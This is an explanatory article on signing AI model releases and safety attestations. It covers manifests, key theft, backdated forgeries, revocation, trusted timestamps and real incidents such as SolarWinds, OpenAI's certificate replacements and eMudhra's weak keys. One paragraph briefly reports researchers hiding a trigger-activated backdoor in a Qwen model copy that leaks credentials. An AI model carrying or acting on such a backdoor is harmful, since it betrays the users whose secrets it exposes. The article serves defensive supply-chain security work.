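# Keeping signatures on AI model releases and safety attestations trustworthy after a signing key leaks

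## What is signed when an AI model is released

Model signing attaches a digital signature to an AI model's files, so that anyone who downloads them can check who published them and whether they have changed since. A developer can sign documents about the model in the same way, such as its test results or a statement that it meets some safety condition. The method comes from ordinary software, where publishers have signed programs and updates for decades, and it reached AI models late. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of an open library for signing models only in April 2025.

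They were responding to a problem with how models are distributed. The team that builds a model into a product is usually not the team that trained it, and often gets its copy from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where outside developers upload model files for others to download. Nothing on those hubs showed that an upload matched what the training team had meant to release.

A signature closes that gap only as long as one number, the signing key, stays secret. Someone who copies the key can sign false documents in the developer's name and backdate them, so the genuine documents come under suspicion too. Several designs limit this damage, and all of them work on the same few objects.

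### Hashes, keys and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash can therefore identify a checkpoint, which is one exact saved set of model weights. One more training step produces a different checkpoint with a different hash.

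A key pair consists of two matching numbers. The owner keeps the signing key *sk* to itself and publishes the public key *pk*. For a message *m*, the two operations are

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = accept or reject.

Verification accepts a signature σ if the signer made it from exactly *m* with the matching *sk*. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly make a signature that verification will accept for a new message. Neither formula includes a name or a date. If a date appears, it is part of *m*, and the signer can set it to anything.

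A certificate supplies the missing name. In this short document, a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, usually for a fixed period. A reader who already holds the authority's public key can check that statement and then trust the key inside it. In a self-signed certificate, the key's owner signs the statement, so no outside party confirms the name.

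### Signing a release step by step

The example throughout is an invented laboratory that publishes a model and a safety report on 1 March. The release directory holds the weights, split over several large files, along with a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table that cuts text into the units the model reads), a prompt template that wraps each user's message, and the safety report. The laboratory signs everything with one long-lived key.

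The usual format for the job is OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, named after the Open Source Security Foundation, the industry body behind it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from a group whose contributors work at Google, NVIDIA, IBM and other companies, recommends OMS and sets out the procedure:

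1. The signing program hashes every file in the directory. It can hash many files in parallel, and it can cut very large files into pieces and hash the pieces.
2. It writes down each file's path beside its hash. Once signed, this list is the release manifest.
3. It puts the list into a canonical form, with one fixed order and encoding. Two lists with the same entries in a different order are different strings of bytes, and a signature on one would fail on the other. The program can also compute a root hash over the whole list, a single number by which other documents can refer to the model.
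4. It signs the canonical list with the signing key.
5. It saves the result as a separate file that travels beside the model. Because this detached signature leaves the model files untouched, one method works for every file format.
6. The person who downloads the release runs the check. The program verifies the signature on the list, hashes the files on disk again and compares. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

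For files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the laboratory computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *M*), where *M* is the canonical form of the pairs (*p*ᵢ, H(*f*ᵢ)) and H is the hash function. The signed list is perhaps a few kilobytes, but because it contains the hash of every file, the signature also protects hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model. The signature check succeeded at first, but it failed after the configuration file was deleted, even though the weights were unchanged.

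The signature file has three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, a standard format that links a subject, identified by its hash, to a claim of a declared type, called the predicate. Here it carries the list of paths and hashes. A DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) envelope wraps the statement and keeps it together with its signature. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, named after an open project for software signing. It adds the material needed to check the signature, which can be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with an entry from a public log. SLSA's *Software attestations*, guidance written for ordinary software, recommends the same envelope and statement format, so little of this is specific to AI.

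OMS lets the signer choose the type of key. It accepts a bare key pair with no certificate, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's own authority or a public one, and Sigstore's "keyless" method, which still uses a key, but only briefly and under a certificate tied to a login. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library's own page, adds keys kept inside a hardware device that signs on request. The resulting files look much alike, but the risk of key theft differs a good deal. The page's example of a bare key writes the signing key to an ordinary file on disk, where anyone with access to the machine could copy it.

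Anyone checking a signature has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. A forger can sign an altered model with a new key and put the matching public key in the bundle, and the signature will be mathematically valid. This is why users supply the expected key, certificate or identity when they run the verification commands.

### Why the signature has to cover the whole bundle

A release can also be packed into a single file, which is then signed, as has long been done with software. This seems simpler, but Red Hat objects mainly because changing one line of the configuration means signing and redistributing the entire package, and a user who needs only part of it must download and check all of it.

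The other habit is to sign each file separately, which causes a more serious problem. Every signature can be valid even if nobody approved the combination of files. Someone could pair the example laboratory's March weights with the prompt template from an older release, and each file would pass verification. A signed manifest avoids both problems because it fixes which files belong together and still lets users check only the files they use.

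Signing the weights alone is weaker still. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) found that templates and settings left outside the signature can change what users see while the weights stay intact, and that signing the whole bundle closes this gap.

A manifest covers only the files it lists. Sigstore's *model_signing* library can leave files out, and the sample code in its documentation skips README.md. On Hugging Face, that file is the model card, where developers commonly describe a model's limits and test results. A release signed this way would still pass the check if someone rewrote every safety statement on the card. The example assumes that the laboratory's manifest lists every file in the release, including the safety report.

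### Three kinds of claim

Listing the safety report in the manifest fixes the report's bytes, but it does not make the laboratory answerable for any particular sentence in a machine-readable form. For that, the laboratory needs an attestation, which is a signed statement by a named party about a particular artifact. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts the possible claims into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a generic property claim covers anything else someone might assert about the model, such as a benchmark score.

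| Document | Kind of claim | What the signer asserts | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release manifest | Integrity | These files have these hashes | Everything, by hashing the files again |
| Training record | Provenance | This model came from these data by this process | Little, without access to the training systems |
| Evaluation report | Generic property | This checkpoint scored so much on this test | The score, if both the weights and the test are public |
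| Safety attestation | Generic property | This checkpoint meets this safety condition | Often only part of the evidence |

Items in the lower rows depend more on trust in the signer. If a thief forges a manifest for altered weights, anyone who kept the original files can compare them and see the difference. A forged safety attestation about the genuine checkpoint cannot be checked this way, because the weights are unchanged. A reader would have to repeat the evaluation or find out from another source what the laboratory said.

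People who work on OMS have not settled whether property claims belong in the release manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a producer could add the model card as a field in the signed statement. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by project contributor ralphbean, argues against putting such material there. Security scans and audits keep arriving after release, often from other organisations, and if the manifest covered a file that collects them, each addition would break the original signature. He proposes that each party sign its own statement instead. His companion proposal, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, has each statement name the model by its root hash, so that nobody can move a test result from one checkpoint to another.

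If attestations are kept separate from the manifest, someone can delete an unwelcome one without leaving a trace in the manifest. He proposes that users set a rule requiring certain attestations from certain signers. For safety statements, the case for separation looks stronger, because an outside evaluator who finishes in April cannot add a finding to a manifest signed on 1 March. However, separation requires users to know which documents should be there.

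### Who signs releases now

Most of the signing that companies have documented is of the first kind, integrity. The clearest case is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* reports that it has since adopted the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

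NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature cannot rule out earlier tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI wants models signed as early as possible because an insider could alter one between the end of training and the day of release. NVIDIA also signs models made by other companies. The worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Meta's Llama 3.1, and a successful check there confirms that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match what Meta supplied. In the same instructions, users download NVIDIA's certificate from an NGC web address. Users who download it again for each check must trust that address as well as the signature, so keeping a copy is safer.

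IBM announced in October 2025 that it was signing all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it puts on Hugging Face, although IBM's *Signature verification* instructions still call the feature experimental. Red Hat documents how to check a signed Granite model in its own registry. Around the time OMS came out, HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, said Google was at the prototype stage.

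Hugging Face is the largest gap in model signing. It hosts more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), which also reports that many repositories offer only limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin. The survey *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the hub's protections as scans for malware, unsafe files in Python's pickle format and leaked secrets. These scans look for known dangers in a file but don't establish who made it. ralphbean's undated proposal on naming notes that Hugging Face had no feature for signing the files it receives. Developers can still upload their own signatures, as IBM does.

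There is little public evidence on whether frontier developers sign their releases. The Coalition for Secure AI has a steering committee co-chair from Anthropic and two editors from Google on its paper, but the only adopter the paper describes is NVIDIA, and a seat on a standards committee is not evidence that a company signs its own releases. Many frontier models also never leave their developer's servers, so outsiders cannot hash the weights. For these closed models, the documents that matter to outsiders are the evaluation report and the safety attestation, and they must trust the developer for the hash of the checkpoint those documents describe, unless the evaluation ran and was signed inside secure hardware.

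Signatures protect users less when many models are unsigned. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who insist on a signature. A distributor who alters a model can also delete its signature file, and on a hub where most models are unsigned, a missing signature won't look suspicious. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in joint guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), advise companies to check signatures before testing a model's behaviour and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

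### What a valid signature shows

If a user checks the laboratory's release in April and the check succeeds, the user knows that someone able to use the laboratory's signing key signed this manifest, and that the files on disk match the files it lists.

A valid signature does not show the user that the safety report is true. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. This limit applies to all signed files. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a small hardware device for signing files of any format, warns that the device's signature does not make a file safe to open or run. The signature does identify who made a safety claim, so if the claim proves false, readers can trust that party less in future. It also lets readers detect whether the laboratory has replaced the report with a better-worded one, because the hashes would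 no longer match.

In 2026, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that made it reveal project credentials when triggered, Help Net Security reports. They thought almost nothing a typical company runs would detect it. Checking the copy against a signature from Alibaba on the original files would have shown that it had been altered, but the check would have passed if someone had planted the backdoor before Alibaba signed the files.

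A valid signature shows that someone able to use the signing key made it, but verification cannot tell the rightful holder from anyone else who has the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about keys held inside secure chips, where a valid signature looks the same whether the key is authorised or an attacker has already extracted it.

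On 10 June, someone copies the example laboratory's signing key. The original stays in place, so the laboratory notices nothing and keeps signing with it. It discovers the theft on 1 July. By then, its March manifest and safety report have been public for four months, and the thief has been able to sign anything for 21 days, including a different safety report backdated to 1 March. Both safety reports would pass the check described above, because it uses only the public key, the document and the signature.

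## What a stolen key does to old signatures

A signing key is compromised when someone without authority can produce signatures that verify under the owner's public key. Usually someone has copied the signing key. An intruder who can make the key sign on request, without seeing it, has the same power while the access lasts, and so does anyone who can calculate the key from public information. The CA/Browser Forum's *SCXX Ballot proposal*, a draft rule from the body where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on standards, would treat calculable keys much like stolen ones by requiring certificate authorities to refuse certificates for either.

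News reports use "compromised" more loosely, for at least four different failures, and a new key repairs only some of them.

| What went wrong | Is it a key compromise? | Does a new key help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the signing key | Yes | Yes, once users reject the old one |
| The key stayed in place but signed for the wrong person | Yes, while the access lasts | Only after the owner closes the way in |
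| Someone corrupted the files before an honest signing | No | No, the new key would sign the same bad files |
| The authorised signer signed a falsehood | No | No |

DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had a failure of the second kind in April 2026. An attacker contacted its support desk by chat and sent malware disguised as a screenshot. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, the attacker then used a limited function of the internal support portal to obtain "extended validation" code-signing certificates, which authorities issue only after stricter identity checks. The attacker did not need a copy of DigiCert's key, because DigiCert's own systems signed the certificates. DigiCert revoked the certificates and described their number as "limited" (DigiCert, 2026).

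The last row matters most for safety documents. Suppose the example laboratory's head of evaluation signs a report that says the model passed a test it failed. The key has not been compromised, and only evidence about the test itself can expose the lie.

### The SolarWinds attack

Official accounts of the 2020 SolarWinds attack don't support the common claim that a signing key leaked. Attackers whom the US government identifies as Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into updates for Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and agencies use to manage their networks. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the attackers added a malicious file to SolarWinds' software lifecycle, and SolarWinds then signed it under its legitimate certificate.

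CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds brought in, explains how they did it. A hidden tool on the build server checked every second for a running copy of Microsoft's build program. When that program was compiling Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a doctored version before the compiler read it, then restored the original afterwards. It also compared hashes before the swap, so that an unexpected version of the file would not break the build and alert the developers. SolarWinds then signed the compromised build, as it signed every build. Keeping the signing key safe would not have prevented this. This is the third failure in the table, and it would also happen at a laboratory if someone swapped a weight file after training ended but before the laboratory signed the manifest.

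The confusion is understandable. SolarWinds (2021) described the certificate as "compromised" when revoking it on 8 March 2021, although the reason it gave was that good practice is to revoke any certificate associated with a security incident. The same attackers also took signing keys that belonged to their victims. CISA reports that, inside victims' networks, they compromised the certificates that sign SAML tokens, which let a user of one system log in to another. They then made valid tokens for themselves and used them to get into email and other hosted services.

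Revoking SolarWinds' certificate took a lot of work, even though nobody is known to have stolen it. SolarWinds' published table of Orion versions lists eight affected by the revocation, three of which contained the backdoor. SolarWinds also had to rebuild and re-sign other products it had signed with the same certificate, including file-transfer servers and free tools. The work took time, and N-able's *Digital Certificate Update for MSP Products* (2020), a notice to customers from what was then part of SolarWinds, announced an extension of the revocation date. The certificate remained valid for about twelve weeks after CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion on 13 December 2020.

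### Backdating

The theft of the example laboratory's key on 10 June is the plainest of the four failures. Let *r* be the genuine safety report and *r*′ the thief's version, each with "1 March" written at the top:

σ = Sign(*sk*, (*r*, "1 March")), which the laboratory computed on 1 March

σ′ = Sign(*sk*, (*r*′, "1 March")), which the thief computed on 15 June

Verify(*pk*, (*r*, "1 March"), σ) = accept

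Verify(*pk*, (*r*′, "1 March"), σ′) = accept

In June, the thief can sign anything the laboratory could have signed in March, and the signature will verify just the same. With a deterministic scheme such as Ed25519, a common choice, the thief's signature would be bit-for-bit identical to the one the laboratory would have produced for the same text. So even an expert couldn't tell from the signature which of them made it.

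The thief might forge a report that the model passed a test it failed, so that a cautious company deploys the model. Or the forged report might contain an alarming finding, so that the laboratory appears to have hidden it.

Anyone who saved the genuine report in March can still tell it from the forged one. A company that first considers the model in July has no saved copy and would have to ask the laboratory which report is genuine, and the laboratory has an interest in the answer. If the March report included an embarrassing result, the laboratory could now disown the report by claiming that the thief forged it.

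The laboratory can backdate a report itself, even if no one has stolen the key. It can write a more favorable report at any time, date it "1 March" and sign it, and the signature will pass the check. If the key has been stolen and two versions turn up, the laboratory can blame the thief.

### Why revocation does not sort true from false

The normal response to a stolen key is to revoke it, which means publicly declaring that nobody should trust it any more. The laboratory can revoke the key entirely or from a stated date. The table shows what happens to three documents under each choice. The third is a genuine correction notice that the laboratory signed on 20 June, before it knew of the theft.

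| Revocation | Genuine report, signed 1 March | Forged report, signed 15 June, dated 1 March | Genuine notice, signed and dated 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Entire key | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| From 10 June, by the date in the document | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Revoking the key entirely discards the true report along with the false one, and not revoking it leaves both accepted. Revoking it only from 10 June does worse than either here, because it removes an honest document that carries its real date and keeps the false report, which was backdated.

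After a signing key is stolen, users need to accept only signatures that verify and were made before the theft. They can check whether the date written in a document is earlier than the theft, but the document may have been signed after its written date. Neither the document nor the signature contains the actual signing time, so someone other than the signer has to supply it, for instance through a timestamp or an entry in a public log.

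Even then the laboratory has to get *T* right. It discovered the theft on 1 July and must use its system records to work out when the key was copied. If the thief copied the key on 2 June and the laboratory announces 10 June, forgeries from the eight days in between will be accepted as genuine. If it chooses a date that is too early, genuine documents will be rejected. Investigators often need time to find the full extent of an intrusion. SecurityWeek reports that after the attack on DigiCert on 2 April, the company did not find the second infected machine until 14 April.

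Software companies avoid most of this problem by replacing the old releases. SolarWinds gave its customers new builds signed with a new certificate, and hardly anyone needed the old ones. A safety report is different because its value depends partly on when it was signed. If the laboratory re-signs the March report in July, the new signature shows what the laboratory asserts in July, but a regulator or customer may want to know what it asserted before it put the model on sale.

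### Four tests for a signing design

Any design that claims compromise resilience should have an answer to each of these questions. The answers here apply to a single long-lived key.

1. *Are signatures from before the theft still credible?* Only to readers who kept their own copies, or who can find someone they trust who did.
2. *What can a thief forge between the theft and its discovery?* Any document, with any date. The thief can go on after discovery too, against users who have not heard of the revocation.
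3. *How does the signer recover?* It makes a new key, gets the new public key to every user through a channel the thief doesn't control, and re-signs whatever is still needed.
4. *Who must be trusted?* The laboratory alone, to guard the key, to date its documents honestly and to give a true account of the theft.

The fourth answer involves no outsider, so after a leak readers have nobody else to ask. Most improvements on the other three tests come from bringing in another party, and readers then need a reason to trust that party as well.

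### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI faced this problem twice in the spring of 2026 with the keys that sign its applications. In late March, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads. The malicious versions were online for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026), but an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them on 31 March. OpenAI disclosed on 10 April, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that this workflow helped to sign its macOS apps and had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. Developers use notarization credentials to submit apps to Apple for a check.

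OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. Outsiders can't check this reasoning without the logs, and OpenAI chose not to rely on it. It treated the certificate as compromised, hired an outside forensics firm, switched to a new certificate and published new builds of its Mac apps. It found no malware signed in its name. It traced the incident to a misconfigured workflow, which referred to outside code by a movable label instead of a fixed hash and set no minimum age for new packages.

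OpenAI published the second disclosure, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), on 13 May. The company reported that malware from an attack on another open-source library had infected two employees' devices and reached a limited set of source code repositories through them. Some of these repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products, and OpenAI also named Android in its answers to users.

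This time OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken some credentials, which it described as limited, but left open whether these included signing keys. It did not repeat its April argument that theft was unlikely. OpenAI said it had found no misuse of the credentials and no malicious software signed with its certificates. As a precaution, it again replaced the certificates and began re-signing all its applications. It had started introducing tighter controls on new packages after April, but the two devices didn't have them yet. The macOS certificate introduced in April apparently lasted about five weeks.

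Both times, OpenAI delayed full revocation until about a month after it disclosed the incident: 8 May in the first case and 12 June in the second. Each time it said it wanted users to update first, because once a certificate is revoked, macOS may block new downloads and first launches of every app signed under it, including genuine ones. It promised to revoke earlier if it saw signs of misuse. If someone had taken the first certificate on 31 March, it would have remained unrevoked for another 38 days.

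### Notarization as a second check

The delay was tolerable because by default macOS blocks a downloaded app that Apple hasn't notarized, even if the developer's signature is valid. Before distributing an app outside Apple's store, a developer submits the signed app to Apple, which scans it automatically and notarizes it if it finds nothing wrong. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse any new notarization under the old certificates. A thief could still have signed malware as OpenAI, but a Mac would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning.

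This gets around the revocation dilemma for apps. The genuine older versions already had Apple's approval and kept working, while new forgeries could no longer get it. Because Apple's records separated the two, a false date inside a forged app would not have helped the thief. OpenAI also reviewed the notarizations made with its credentials and confirmed that it had expected all of them. When a signing key is used without a service like Apple's, its owner has no comparable list of what a thief has signed.

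The protection was weaker before Apple's block took effect. The workflow that ran the malicious code in April had access to both the certificate and the notarization credentials. Someone who stole both could have submitted malware in OpenAI's name, with Apple's automatic scan as the main obstacle. A second check helps most when a thief can't get past both checks by breaking into one machine. Notarization also covers only Macs and requires everyone to trust Apple.

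Changing the certificate also caused problems for some customers. Companies that let only approved programs run on their Macs can identify OpenAI by its Apple developer number or by the fingerprint (the hash) of its certificate. OpenAI tells these companies that the number stayed the same but the fingerprint changed. A rule based on the number probably needs no edit, but it may keep accepting the old certificate until revocation takes effect. A rule based on the fingerprint can block the genuine new apps until an administrator updates the rule, which then rejects the old certificate. Keeping your own copy of a model publisher's certificate is normally safer, but when the publisher replaces its key, genuine new releases can be blocked in the same way until you update your copy.

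These keys signed applications, and neither disclosure mentions a key for model releases or safety documents. The incidents therefore show how a frontier laboratory handles exposed signing keys, but they are not cases of forged model evidence.

Downloaded weights have no default equivalent of Apple's notarization. The user's computer checks the manifest, files and signature against a public key, and no outside party has to confirm that it has seen the release before. A hub's malware scan serves a similar purpose to Apple's, but passing it isn't evidence that the named developer meant to publish the files. A thief still needs a way to get a forged release to users, so the login on the laboratory's hub account is a modest second barrier. That login doesn't protect copies on other sites or safety reports that people send to each other directly.

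Revocation is also harder for models. If the laboratory signed with a bare key, there is no certificate for an authority to revoke, so the laboratory has to warn every user some other way. The closest equivalent to Apple's check would be for the program that loads the model to accept only releases that an independent service has also recorded.

### When the scope of a compromise changes

OpenAI could at least list the certificates it had to replace, but eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, got its list wrong. On 17 October 2026 a researcher using the name Wayne reported that anyone could calculate the signing keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities, which issue certificates on behalf of a root key. Browser makers began blocking the eight the same day, and eMudhra revoked them on 18 October. Wayne then posted a short message signed with one of the keys, according to The Indian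 Express' *‘Potentially catastrophic’* (2026). The signature verified even though it was unauthorised and nobody had stolen the key.

The keys belonged to an elliptic-curve scheme. In such a scheme, the signing key is a number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* = *d*·*G*, which is a fixed public point *G* added to itself *d* times. When *d* is a random 384-bit number, nobody can feasibly work it out from *Q*. All eight of eMudhra's signing keys were below 256, and the smallest was 4, so they could be found by trying every candidate. Financial Express' *eMudhra exits global certificate business after security lapse* (2026) reports that the security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight in less than a second.

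Early accounts of the cause seem to conflict. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* reports that Google's browser security team blamed the weakness on keys generated with too little randomness. India's cybersecurity agency took the same view. According to The New Indian Express's *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026), eMudhra blamed a step that encrypted the keys for transport and then decrypted them, producing weak keys alongside the strong ones.

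eMudhra's full report of 10 November largely reconciles them. Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, summarises it: on 30 April 2025 the company correctly generated 16 keys inside hardware security modules, devices built never to give out a key. Because it planned to move the keys to another vendor's modules, its staff had written a Python script to wrap and unwrap them. During a rehearsal, one line of the script cut eight of the keys to their first byte. The script saved the shortened copies under labels almost identical to the originals', and staff sent the wrong ones for certification. "Insufficient randomness" is therefore a fair description of what outsiders could see, since one byte allows only 256 values. As an explanation it is wrong, at least on eMudhra's account, because the generator had worked.

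There had been a warning in June 2025, when eMudhra told Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the browser maker's public issue tracker, that it had signed the revocation lists of six intermediate authorities with the wrong keys. It fixed this by re-signing the lists with the keys that matched the certificates, but those keys were the weak ones.

On 7 November, eMudhra revoked eight more authorities, whose keys came from the same ceremony but were of the older RSA type. On 19 October it had written that these keys took a different path through the script and were unaffected. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that they had gone through the same step as the first eight. The script did not shorten them, but it left their secret parts in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, outside the hardware's protection. Mahadik also mentions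 a later import, in July 2025, as the point where the company may have mishandled them. eMudhra had said that the first eight authorities never issued a certificate to any website or user, but it listed 195 certificates from the RSA authorities.

Nobody has shown that anyone copied the RSA keys, but eMudhra couldn't prove they had stayed protected, and the surviving logs were not enough to settle the question. eMudhra recorded the revocation under the code for an authority that has ceased operation, and participants in the Mozilla discussion asked why it had not used the code for a key compromise. The choice of code affects old signatures, because a possible leak casts doubt on everything the key ever signed, while an authority's closure alone need not. OpenAI had a comparable lack of proof in April and chose the more cautious description.

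Browser and operating system makers acted before the facts were certain. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft decided to remove all ten of eMudhra's remaining root certificates from 16 November and Apple planned to stop trusting them on 30 November.

The example laboratory could face the same problem. Suppose it announces in July that the theft took place on 10 June, and in August its investigators find that the thief had access from 20 May. Every document signed in those three weeks is now in doubt, though the laboratory had told readers to keep trusting them. No cut-off date would have helped with eMudhra's eight weak keys, because anyone could have calculated the private keys as soon as the certificates became public.

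## Independent proof of when a signature was made

Both of the example laboratory's safety reports are dated 1 March, and both signatures verify, but only the genuine signature existed in March. The thief made the other on 15 June. Someone who first sees the reports in July can be shown proof of this difference with a trusted timestamp, which is a statement, signed by an outside organisation called a timestamp authority, that certain data existed by a certain time. The laboratory has to get the timestamp when it signs the report, because one obtained in July would prove only that the signature existed by July.

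### How a trusted timestamp works

The usual protocol is RFC 3161, one of the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, describe a request and a reply. For the March report, the procedure is:

1. The laboratory signs the report as before: σ = Sign(*sk*, (*r*, "1 March")).
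2. It sends the authority the hash H(σ), which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256. It should add a random number for the authority to repeat, so that nobody can substitute an old reply.
3. The authority reads the time *t* from its clock and signs a token, τ = Sign(*sk*ₐ, (H(σ), *t*, serial number)). It uses the key *sk*ₐ only for timestamps.
4. The laboratory checks that the token contains the right hash and a plausible time, then stores it beside the signature.

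The authority never receives the report, and the standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking its length. Its token is therefore not an endorsement of the report's claims.

The laboratory sends a hash of the signature because a timestamp on the report alone would prove that the text existed, but not that anyone had signed it. Suppose the laboratory timestamped an unsigned draft in February, then dropped the draft because it overstated the results. A thief who took the draft, its timestamp token and the signing key could sign the draft in June, and the token would still be dated February.

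A token gives only the latest possible date for a signature, which the laboratory could have made long before it requested the token. That is enough here, because the reader only needs to know whether the signature existed before the theft. Clock errors also rarely matter. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

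A laboratory can run its own timestamp authority, but the tokens would prove little to outsiders, because the laboratory could set the clock back. Abak (2026) applies the same reasoning to revoked keys in *AIREP*, a proposed protocol for signed records of decisions by AI systems. A time declared by the signer cannot make an old signature count again, so a reader who wants to rely on that signature needs a time from an independent source.

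### The acceptance rule

Let *T* be the moment when the compromise began, and let δ be the accuracy of the authority's clock. A reader accepts a document *m* with signature σ and token τ if all three of these hold:

- Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = accept
- τ is a valid token for H(σ) from an authority the reader trusts
- *t* + δ < *T*

If nobody has reported a theft, the last condition is always met. The table applies the rule to six documents from the example, first with the laboratory's original estimate of *T* and then with the date its investigators reach in August.

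| Document | Date written in it | Time in the token | If *T* is 10 June | If *T* is 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine safety report | 1 March | 1 March | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine evaluation update | 25 May | 25 May | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged evaluation update | 28 May | 28 May | Accepted | Rejected |
| Forged safety report | 1 March | 15 June | Rejected | Rejected |
| Forged safety report | 1 March | No token | Rejected | Rejected |
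| Genuine correction notice | 20 June | 20 June | Rejected | Rejected |

The thief can write any date in the report but cannot get an honest authority to issue a token for a past date. Leaving out the token doesn't help if readers insist on one. Under the rule, the laboratory can still write a more favourable report in early May and date it 1 March, because the three conditions don't require readers to compare the written date with the time in the token. A reader who does compare them will see that there is no proof the report existed before May.

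The rule can't authenticate the correction notice. After the theft, both the laboratory and the thief can get accurate timestamp tokens for whatever they sign, so the time of a signature no longer shows which of them made it. The laboratory has to sign the notice again with a new key. This is a smaller loss than losing the March report, because a correction dated July is still useful.

Adams and colleagues give a slightly different test, which compares the token's time with the time of revocation. This test can accept forgeries if the owner is slow to notice the theft. If the laboratory revokes its key on 1 July and gives that as the revocation time, a forgery with a token from 15 June will pass. To exclude it, the laboratory must also publish the earlier date when the compromise began, and readers' software must use that date.

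### When the start of the theft is uncertain

In August the laboratory moves *T* back from 10 June to 20 May. Readers then reject the forged update of 28 May, which they had accepted until then, but also the genuine update of 25 May. Investigators may know only that the key was safe on one date and that someone had misused it by another. A cautious reader would use the earlier date as *T* and ask the laboratory to re-sign anything genuine it signed between the two dates.

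Adobe used a cut-off of this kind in 2012, after someone signed malicious code with one of its certificates. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that Adobe would revoke the certificate on 4 October for all code signed after 10 July. That cut-off was about two weeks before the 25 July signature timestamp on one of the malicious files Adobe listed. The revocation also covered genuine Adobe software signed after 10 July, and Adobe issued updates under a new certificate for all affected products.

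Letting the signer choose *T* also lets it disown a signature it regrets. If the March report proves embarrassing, the laboratory could claim that the thief had the key in February. The timestamp would still be correct, but the report would fail the rule. Adams and colleagues allow for a policy that limits how long a signer has to declare a compromise. Under such a policy, a signature isn't guaranteed until that period ends.

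Suppose the period is 90 days. The March report becomes final on 30 May, and the laboratory can't disown it after that. The update of 25 May stays open until 23 August, so the laboratory can still withdraw it when the investigators report early that month. But if a thief goes unnoticed for more than 90 days after signing a forgery, the laboratory can't disown that either. A longer period allows more time to detect a theft, but it also gives a signer more time to escape an old statement. For safety reports, I expect the aims of catching thefts and holding signers to their statements to conflict often, since intrusions can take months to find and customers want an answer before they deploy a model.

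### A log that outsiders can check

Readers of a token have to trust the authority completely, because nothing in the token would reveal a false date. A transparency log reduces the trust needed by making the record public and letting outsiders check that the operator only ever adds to it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue to websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

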